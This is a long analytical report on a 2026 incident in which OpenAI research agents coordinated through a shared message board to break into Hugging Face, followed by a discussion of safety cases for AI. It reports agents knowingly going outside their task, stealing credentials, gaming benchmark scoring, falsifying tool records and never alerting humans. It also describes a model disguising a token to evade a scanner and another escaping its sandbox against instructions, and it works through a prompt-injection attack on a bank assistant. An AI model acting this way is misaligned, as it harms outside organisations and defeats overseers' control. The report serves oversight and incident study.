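- **20 July:** OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

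### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an "autonomous agent framework" working from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The company could tell how the attacker got in and which credentials it touched, but not which model it used. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open model without safeguards, but did not consider that a developer might have been testing its own model.

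Hugging Face published a fuller timeline later that month, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the quoted timeline, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July, using logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. This was probably the rented third-party sandbox that the agents had broken into and used as a staging post.

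The total of 17,600 actions is a better measure of how much evidence the investigators had to read than of how much damage the agents did. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed and led nowhere. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with 3,779 actions on 9 July, before the agents had any Hugging Face credentials, and another 7,677 on 11 July.

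Hugging Face used language models to read the logs, which it says took hours instead of the days people would have needed. It first tried commercial models, but their suppliers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

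Based on these actions, Hugging Face believed that the attacker expected to find the benchmark's solutions on its platform and had come to steal them. It also noticed some restraint. Fortune quotes an account of the attack in which every destructive command that the agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud services carried a setting that only simulates the action. But OpenAI's report describes agents creating new workloads on Hugging Face's computers and changing a private code repository, so the restraint was only partial.

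### What the developer could see

OpenAI had its own monitoring records, the agents' reasoning and their training history, so its account begins in April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory. In May, during training, agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving requests for it there, and other agents answered.

OpenAI lists several warnings that it missed or underestimated. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed Artifactory by overloading it, the company found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume on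 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI did not at first connect the attack to itself. On 17 July, it read about the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, an alarm about different actions, inside OpenAI's own network, led it to start an investigation. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, and its investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the discovery from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

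This match is the best-supported finding in the case because the two companies had kept their records separately and neither could have arranged the overlap.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to some impossible tasks, the research model's training to be very persistent, and messages from other agents that drew each new arrival in. In support of the first cause, it reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up on the board as any other.

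This association is strong, but it doesn't separate the difficulty of a task from the time an agent spends on it. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, and an agent that can't finish its task has more time to find the board.

OpenAI also searched the reasoning from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and their sharing of data through unauthorised channels rose sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. In one example, an agent had to set the time shown on a post, but the website had no such function. The agent took control of its machine to change the time and earned a reward for the result. Training is therefore a plausible cause, but proving it would require training the model again without those rewards.

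The report's claims about prevention need more caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alarm came two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue. Better monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alerts, so the more important change may be OpenAI's new rule that teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

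In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its ordinary product software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had shut down the main model by 25 July.

### Seven questions and six days

METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report: Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to answer seven questions that they had agreed with the company on 29 July:

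1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the extent of the damage. It also limited the period to 26 June–13 July, leaving out the messages in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

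The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and an incomplete copy of the message board. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split to fit on the board, and together the entries made up roughly 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

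They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. In all the transcripts, they found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent doing so.

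The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, which made it hard to tell which actions led to others. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test this method, they hid each known time in turn and tried to predict it from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the errors in the long gaps between clusters are probably larger than these tests suggest.

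### How complete was the record?

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators couldn't tell from these transcripts how much was missing, so they checked them against the message board. During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the transcript in which each had been written. The result suggested that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the roughly 285 transcripts supplied by then covered only about 30% of the activity.

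OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search for the board's location. The investigators already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. It traced six more to the agent that wrote them but not to a specific action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when a sandbox restarted. It couldn't find the author of the last one.

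Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts hold a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Those are reasonable best estimates, but they rest on a sample of only 100 messages. One message was untraced, so up to about 5% of all messages could have come from agents outside the collection. Seven had no exact match, so between about 3% and 14% of the activity could be missing from the transcripts.

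The method also can't detect an agent that never posted to the board. OpenAI's final search selected transcripts that mentioned the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. The investigators also found some communication through other channels, which they judged a small minority.

Even so, the sampling was the most valuable part of the investigation's method. It showed that the first collections were badly incomplete and gave OpenAI a specific reason to provide more transcripts, which corrected some misunderstandings. For example, until the third visit the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

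### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators couldn't read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

Wijk and colleagues caught several errors by the analyst agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers expect other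 errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, which creates the risk of shared mistakes that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe. The investigators also considered whether the analysts might deliberately protect the other agents, which would be worse. They saw no sign of this but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face's analysts were less exposed to this problem because they came from a different developer, although Hugging Face had chosen them for another reason.

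The investigators couldn't use the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out the most informative experiment, a counterfactual replay with the message board removed.

### Where the accounts differ

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Logs from its own systems and from a sandbox that the attackers used | Its monitoring records, transcripts and training history | Transcripts and board entries supplied by OpenAI |
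| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it from 7 July |
| Agents' reasoning | Inferred from their actions | Read directly | Read directly, mostly by AI analysts |
| Main motive | Stealing solutions | Cheating by finding solutions | Learning how the test was scored |
| OpenAI's own decisions | Not visible | Described by OpenAI itself | Outside the agreed scope |

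The most interesting disagreement is about motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret codes that prove a task is complete. But they assumed that a second check would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the codes.

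The investigators' evidence on this point is more direct than Hugging Face's because they had the agents' reasoning, but it is still fairly tentative. An AI analyst labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scoring for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels and say that the two motives were often hard to separate, so the data support only the conclusion that the scoring was usually the main motive and that agents often had both.

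The repair depends on what the agents were looking for. If it was solutions, a developer can hide them better, but that won't deter an agent that is trying to find out how its work will be marked.

The reports also differ on smaller facts. On 10 July, an agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI says the agent found 14, while Wijk and colleagues say it quickly found two that worked.

The reports differ more seriously about falsified records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained falsified tool records, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but readers can't tell from the reports.

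Agreement between these two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both rely on data that OpenAI collected, and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own report. The investigators did not see that report in advance or check its claims. Hugging Face is the only party with evidence of its own, and it can confirm what happened on its computers but not how OpenAI trained the model or why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

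### Was the investigation independent?

Critics object that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI agreed to the questions, supplied all the data and the free computing, and could remove anything confidential from the report. It could also have ended the arrangement or refused to invite the same people next time, which gave investigators who wanted to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

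Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. Both concerns affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI's comments also led them to change its emphasis and tone. They still stand by their conclusions, and think early access to a live investigation was worth accepting the terms.

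The investigators had some protections. METR took no payment apart from free computing. The two sides agreed at the start that the report could describe its own scope and terms, whatever else OpenAI removed. In an opening statement on redactions, the investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers still have to trust the investigators on that, but signing a false statement would be a considerable risk for them. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

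The report gives some evidence of its honesty by stating that the first two collections of data were inadequate and that the final one has gaps. Its narrow scope is a bigger concern than any softening of the language. The most useful findings in the Tempe investigation were about the company's reduced crew, unwatched videos and missing safety plan. The corresponding facts at OpenAI are the decisions to let the test run on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July. Only OpenAI has reported on those decisions, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine them.

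No law compelled access, so the alternative to these terms in July 2026 was probably no outside investigation. METR and Redwood therefore had a good reason to accept them. Still, "outside investigation on agreed terms" describes the result more accurately than "independent".

### What one incident can establish

One well-documented incident can disprove a general claim, just as a successful attack in a test can. Since July 2026, developers can no longer claim that agents in separate sandboxes can't coordinate an attack. The incident also shows one route to such an attack, from an impossible task to a shared service, a message board and stolen credentials. Developers can look for the same route in their own systems.

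This incident can't show how often such attacks will happen. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, but their behavior wasn't independent. They read the same messages, and one agent's success drew in hundreds of others. If that agent had failed, the share might have been close to zero. For estimating a rate, 700 attacking agents on one message board are closer to one observation than to 700.

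People also learn only about the incidents that somebody notices. The agents had used message boards since May, but the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not learn how significant this was, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after an alarm about something else. Published cases will include too many incidents that were dramatic or had an outside victim, and too few that ended quietly.

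METR's wider proposal is meant to address this. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Investigators would try to establish the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations, or at least review them.

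By that standard, the Hugging Face investigation is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues list three questions from METR's proposal that they didn't cover: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI has given its own answer to the third. Answering the first requires more than one case, and some of the other tests that reached real organisations in 2026 are candidates. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents was announced in September, but no findings appear to have been published yet.

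## From findings to a safety case

The bank's board has to decide whether customers may keep using the payment assistant. It has an auditor's error counts, an attacker's report and an investigator's account of one theft, and it needs a way to reach a decision from them. Older safety-critical industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulation requires one for nuclear energy, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

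| Part | What it is | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could turn out to be false | The assistant makes at most one unauthorised payment per 100,000 sessions |
| Evidence | A result that someone can inspect | Records of 300,000 test sessions without an unauthorised payment |
| Argument | The reason the evidence supports the claim | An assistant that broke the limit would probably have failed at least once in that many sessions |
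| Assumption | Something the argument needs but the evidence doesn't show | Future sessions will resemble the tested ones |
| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt any of the above | Attackers can send invoices unlike any in the test |

Dong and colleagues split large claims into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. An assumption that needs justifying becomes a "side-claim" with its own argument and evidence. The bank would then have to show that its test sessions resemble real ones, and an outsider could check how it did so.

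In a safety case, audit measurements usually support a claim about a rate. A successful attack is a defeater, meaning evidence that undermines a claim. A failed attack is mostly evidence about that attack and the person who tried it. A forensic explanation can show which assumption in the argument was false and which other claims relied on it. For example, if a bank's assistant obeys text hidden in invoices, the bank should also doubt its claim that the assistant never leaks customers' data.

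### One unauthorised payment per 100,000 sessions

The bank must first define its claim. A session is one customer's conversation with the assistant, and an unauthorised payment is any payment whose payee or amount the customer didn't ask for. The claim also needs limits, such as covering only personal customers who pay emailed invoices in pounds. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) calls a description of such limits an "operational design domain", a term borrowed from self-driving cars. She argues that without one, nobody can assess a general-purpose model's risks, because it has too many possible uses.

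The bank also needs to justify the figure of one in 100,000. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use, including a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The bank could count unauthorised payments in its old app and require the assistant to do no worse.

Suppose the bank then runs 10,000 sessions and finds no unauthorised payments. By the 3/n bound, the true rate could still be 30 per 100,000, which is 30 times the limit. An assistant that failed ten times as often as the claim allows would have a 37% chance of passing this test. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the bank needs 300,000 clean sessions. If one payment goes wrong, it needs about 474,000 sessions in total, with no second failure. It should choose the number in advance, since a tester who can add sessions after each failure has more chances to pass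 by luck.

Somebody also has to notice the failures. If clerks take a minute to check each session, 300,000 sessions take 5,000 hours. If they would spot only half of the unauthorised payments, the bank needs 600,000 sessions.

Suppose the bank gets its 300,000 clean sessions, and then an attacker writes an invoice with hidden text that diverts the payment in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. If one session in 15,000 contains her invoice, those sessions alone will use up the allowance of one failure per 100,000. The bank can't tell from past traffic how many she will send, so her invoice is a defeater for the assumption that future sessions will resemble the tested ones.

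An investigator now tests two changes separately, with 200 payments in each test. She first replaces the hidden text with harmless text. She then restores the hidden text but makes the payment tool take account numbers only from the customer's saved payees. No payment goes to the wrong account in either test. The theft therefore needs both the hidden text and a tool that accepts an account number from an invoice.

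The bank can't stop strangers sending invoices, but it controls the tool. Until now, the tool has asked for confirmation only for payments above £500. The engineers change it to ask before the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount.

They run the attacker's invoice 300 times on the repaired assistant, and no money leaves without the customer's confirmation. The failure rate for that invoice could still be 1%, which is within the limit only if the invoice appears in at most one session in 1,000. As with the £500 rule, the code is better evidence than these runs because an outsider can read it.

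The 300,000 clean sessions came from the old version, and normally the bank would have to repeat them. But the new step can only stop payments. If nothing else changes, any unauthorised payment the new version makes is one that the old version would have made too, so the old count still applies. If the engineers had retrained the model instead, its behaviour could have changed anywhere, and they would have had to restart the count.

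That reasoning itself assumes that the assistant behaves the same way after the tool stops a payment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that changed its behavior after a scanner blocked it from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. The bank should therefore test what its assistant does after a refusal, including whether it tries to add the stranger's account to the saved payees.

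Some doubts remain after the repair:

- A customer may confirm a payment without reading it.
- Someone may change the account number of a payee the customer has already saved.
- The assistant may still send the wrong amount to the right person.
- An update to the model would make the 300,000 sessions out of date.

The bank would do better to replace its one claim with two. The session count supports the claim that, in ordinary use, the assistant makes at most one unauthorised payment per 100,000 sessions. The code supports the claim that no payment reaches a new account without the customer's confirmation. Neither claim covers an attacker who edits a saved payee, so the board has to accept that risk or pay for another repair.

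### How assurance methods treat evidence and confidence

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the machine learning part of a safety case. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a list of the evidence to produce and an argument pattern to fill in. The verification data are hidden from the developers so they can't tune the model to pass. Reviewers have to judge whether the argument at each stage is good enough, since AMLAS doesn't reduce confidence to one number.

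Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, focuses on doubts about a safety case, called defeaters. Its users search for defeaters, record them and show how they resolved each one. They accept a claim when they know of no remaining doubt that would change the decision. They also weigh evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The bank's first 10,000 sessions were weak evidence by that measure, because a clean result is only about 2.7 times as likely from an assistant that fails once in a million sessions as from one that fails once in 10,000. With 300,000 sessions, the worse assistant would almost never produce a clean result.

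Dong and colleagues try to make the whole argument quantitative. They replace the initial claim that a system is acceptably safe with the more precise claim that it meets all its safety requirements. This step needs a side-claim that the requirements are clear, complete and strict enough.

To find the requirements, experts go through each function with guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no". At the bank, these might suggest an overpayment, an underpayment and a missing confirmation. The experts then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures in separate parts combine to cause harm, and use it to calculate how often each part may fail.

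For a classifier, the resulting requirement is a limit on λ, the chance that it mislabels the next random input. Dong and colleagues estimate λ by dividing the possible inputs into small regions:

λ = sum over all regions of (share of inputs in the region × error rate in the region)

They estimate the shares from data on how people use the system, and the error rates by making many slight changes to known examples. They have to assume that a slightly changed example keeps its correct label. Dong and colleagues cite a study of real image collections that supports this assumption. In that study, half the smallest distance between differently labelled images was usually three to seven times the size of the changes that researchers test.

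An invented example is a classifier that reads account numbers from paper invoices at the bank. Three broad groups stand in for the many small regions:

| Invoices | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Phone photographs | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Crumpled paper | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.104% |

Crumpled paper makes up 1% of the inputs but causes nearly half of the errors. If its share rose to 5%, replacing clear scans, λ would nearly triple to 0.30% with no change to the classifier. The bank therefore has to keep measuring what its customers send.

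Suppose a misread number leads to an unauthorised payment only if a second check, which compares the account with the payee's name, also fails. If that check misses 1% of misread numbers, both failures occur in 0.104% × 1% of sessions, or 1.04 per 100,000. This is just over the limit, even without counting other kinds of failure.

Khlaaf rejects this use of fault trees. Engineers developed such techniques for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. She argues that software failures are systematic, because they come from the design and recur until someone changes it. Measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and distracts from the faults in the design.

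Her objection applies less to λ than to the multiplication. Even if a program always fails on the same inputs, the order in which inputs arrive can be random, and λ measures how often a failing one arrives. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the reader and the name check fail independently. Crumpled paper may make both the number and the name hard to read. If the check misses 20% of errors on crumpled paper and 1% of the others, the result is about 10.5 unauthorised payments per 100,000 sessions, ten times the first answer. An attacker would look for an invoice that makes both fail. A fault tree is therefore useful for finding which failures have to coincide, but its final number needs a test of the whole system.

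Dong and colleagues tried their method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The method suits a classifier with a fixed list of labels much better than a language model, whose inputs are harder to divide into regions that each have one right answer.

### OpenAI's safety cases

The developers of the most capable models have borrowed the idea to argue about the risk of catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The bank's confirmation step supports an argument from control. Arguments from inability become harder to make as models improve.

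OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and incident investigation.

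Many of the guidelines' details respond to the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers would attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. It adds that the guidelines don't cover deployment. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that staff would record their dissents in advance, and that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

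Good practices don't make an argument by themselves. The statement "We attacked the sandbox" becomes evidence only when the developer names the claim it supports, such as "no agent can reach the internet", and reports how hard the attackers tried and what they found.

OpenAI had proposed safety cases, and by 18 November it said it had introduced them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access.

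Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will test four claims, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
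- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims are specific enough for evidence to refute them, and they depend on one another. If the last one fails, a record with no attempts at subversion may mean only that nobody detected them. Apollo's result on the last claim therefore limits how much anyone can conclude about the third.

Readers won't see all the evidence Apollo sees. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the missing evidence limits its conclusions.

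### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic has published more of this kind of argument than OpenAI, and outsiders have reviewed several of its documents. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months with its threat models, evidence, safeguards and analysis. It has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full outside review.

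In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR used both the redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR again saw the unredacted text, first in a version from 11 February 2026 and then in one from 3 March. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

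The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a criticism of the argument and doesn't mean that METR found the risk to be high. It shows that an outside reviewer with access to confidential material could publicly reject a developer's argument, which makes METR's milder verdict on the sabotage report more believable.

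METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to change its public report to match. A reader who compares a review with the wrong version of the report could easily conclude that the reviewer had missed something or invented it.

Outside review isn't yet routine. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of it, could have requested an outside review but hadn't, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has also tried writing the risk assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines how AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go wrong, and states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

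A reader of these documents can usually trace a claim to an argument and a description of the evidence, but often not to the evidence itself. Where the company has removed the details, the reader has to rely on METR's statement that it saw them and that they did or didn't support the claim. This is better than relying on the company alone, but an outsider still can't repeat the check the way anyone could with the bank's confirmation code.

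A newer proposal from OpenAI has the same problem. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested on 30 November that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. The proposal would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer's claim to be below a threshold would therefore rest on a number that only the developer could check.

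### From an incident back to the requirement

After an incident, engineers can also use a safety case to trace the failure back to the requirement the system broke. They can then ask which test should have caught the failure, why that test passed, and whether the repaired system meets the requirement. From the answers, they can work out what else in the safety case to doubt.

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model shows what happens without this step. The model was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission,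 but other entrants had already copied the method.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gave them and requires models to be careful with actions that are hard to undo. Both rules apply here, but OpenAI never mentions the Model Spec in its account. OpenAI says its existing evaluations missed the behaviour, but not which requirement they should have tested.

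The omission matters because the right repair depends on why the model broke the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. That helps if the model had forgotten the instruction about Slack, but not if it remembered the instruction and gave the contest's rules priority. OpenAI could test this by introducing the conflict five minutes into some runs and five hours into others. If the model disobeys equally often in both, forgetting isn't the main cause.

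OpenAI may have done all this privately, and it did turn the incidents into new tests. In its public retest, it replayed a small set of past situations with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But it didn't publish the number of replays or misses, so readers can't calculate a limit on the failure rate. In one missed case, the model ran a command to kill every process it could on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. If OpenAI rated that case by its result, the low rating was partly due to luck.

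OpenAI has published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports, according to its *Safety Systems* page. An outsider could judge those reports by whether each one gives the requirement, the test that missed the failure and the retest result.

Sometimes the investigator finds that the system broke no requirement, as with the SABRE flight reservation system. Khlaaf warns against treating such a system as safe. If a customer asks the assistant to pay a forged invoice and it does, it has met the requirement to follow the customer's request. The incident shows that a requirement is missing, perhaps one to warn customers when an account doesn't match the payee's name.

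### The Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design faults behind the fire, and that the people producing it had wasted that chance. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

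The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees a weakness in the safety case method itself, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. A developer with a release date and a large investment in its model has even more incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

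Independent challenge is one proposed remedy, but a reviewer's name on the cover proves little. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had agreed to the work without reading the reports behind it. METR's appendices are more useful because they describe what METR received and how the versions differed, so a reader can see what the reviewer read.

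Assurance 2.0's remedy is to record the defeaters, which makes doubts harder to forget. The Nimrod case shows that recording them isn't enough. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. Somebody also needs the power to withhold approval while an important doubt is unresolved. OpenAI's plan to require dissents and three senior approvals partly meets this need, but all three approvers work for the company that wants to train the model.

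The attacker's role is probably the best protection against confirmation bias, because she succeeds only by finding a failure. The bank could also test its reviewers, as researchers test auditors, by planting a few errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a session count from the wrong version. If the reviewers miss half the errors, the board should rely less on their approval of the real safety case.

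### When an explanation adds assurance

A plausible explanation can also mislead reviewers by making a set of results feel complete. Suppose the supplier says the assistant paid the thief because it was "too eager to help". That would sound just as reasonable if the assistant had misread a digit or the tool had mixed up two payees. The explanation doesn't predict what will happen if the bank changes the invoice, so no such test could count against it.

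The investigator's explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. If the hidden text had been irrelevant and the failure rate had stayed at 15%, the chance of 200 clean runs without it would have been less than one in 100 trillion. Her explanation also showed the bank where to make the repair and why it could keep most of its earlier evidence. The supplier's story provided neither a testable prediction nor this guidance.

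An explanation therefore adds assurance when it changes what the bank can justifiably claim. It should enter the safety case as a claim with its own evidence and defeaters, and the board should ask what result would have proved it wrong. Reviewers should be most careful with explanations offered after the repair, when everyone involved wants the matter closed.

A correct explanation of one failure does not rule out others. Even if the investigator is right about the hidden text, the next thief may get in by editing a saved payee.
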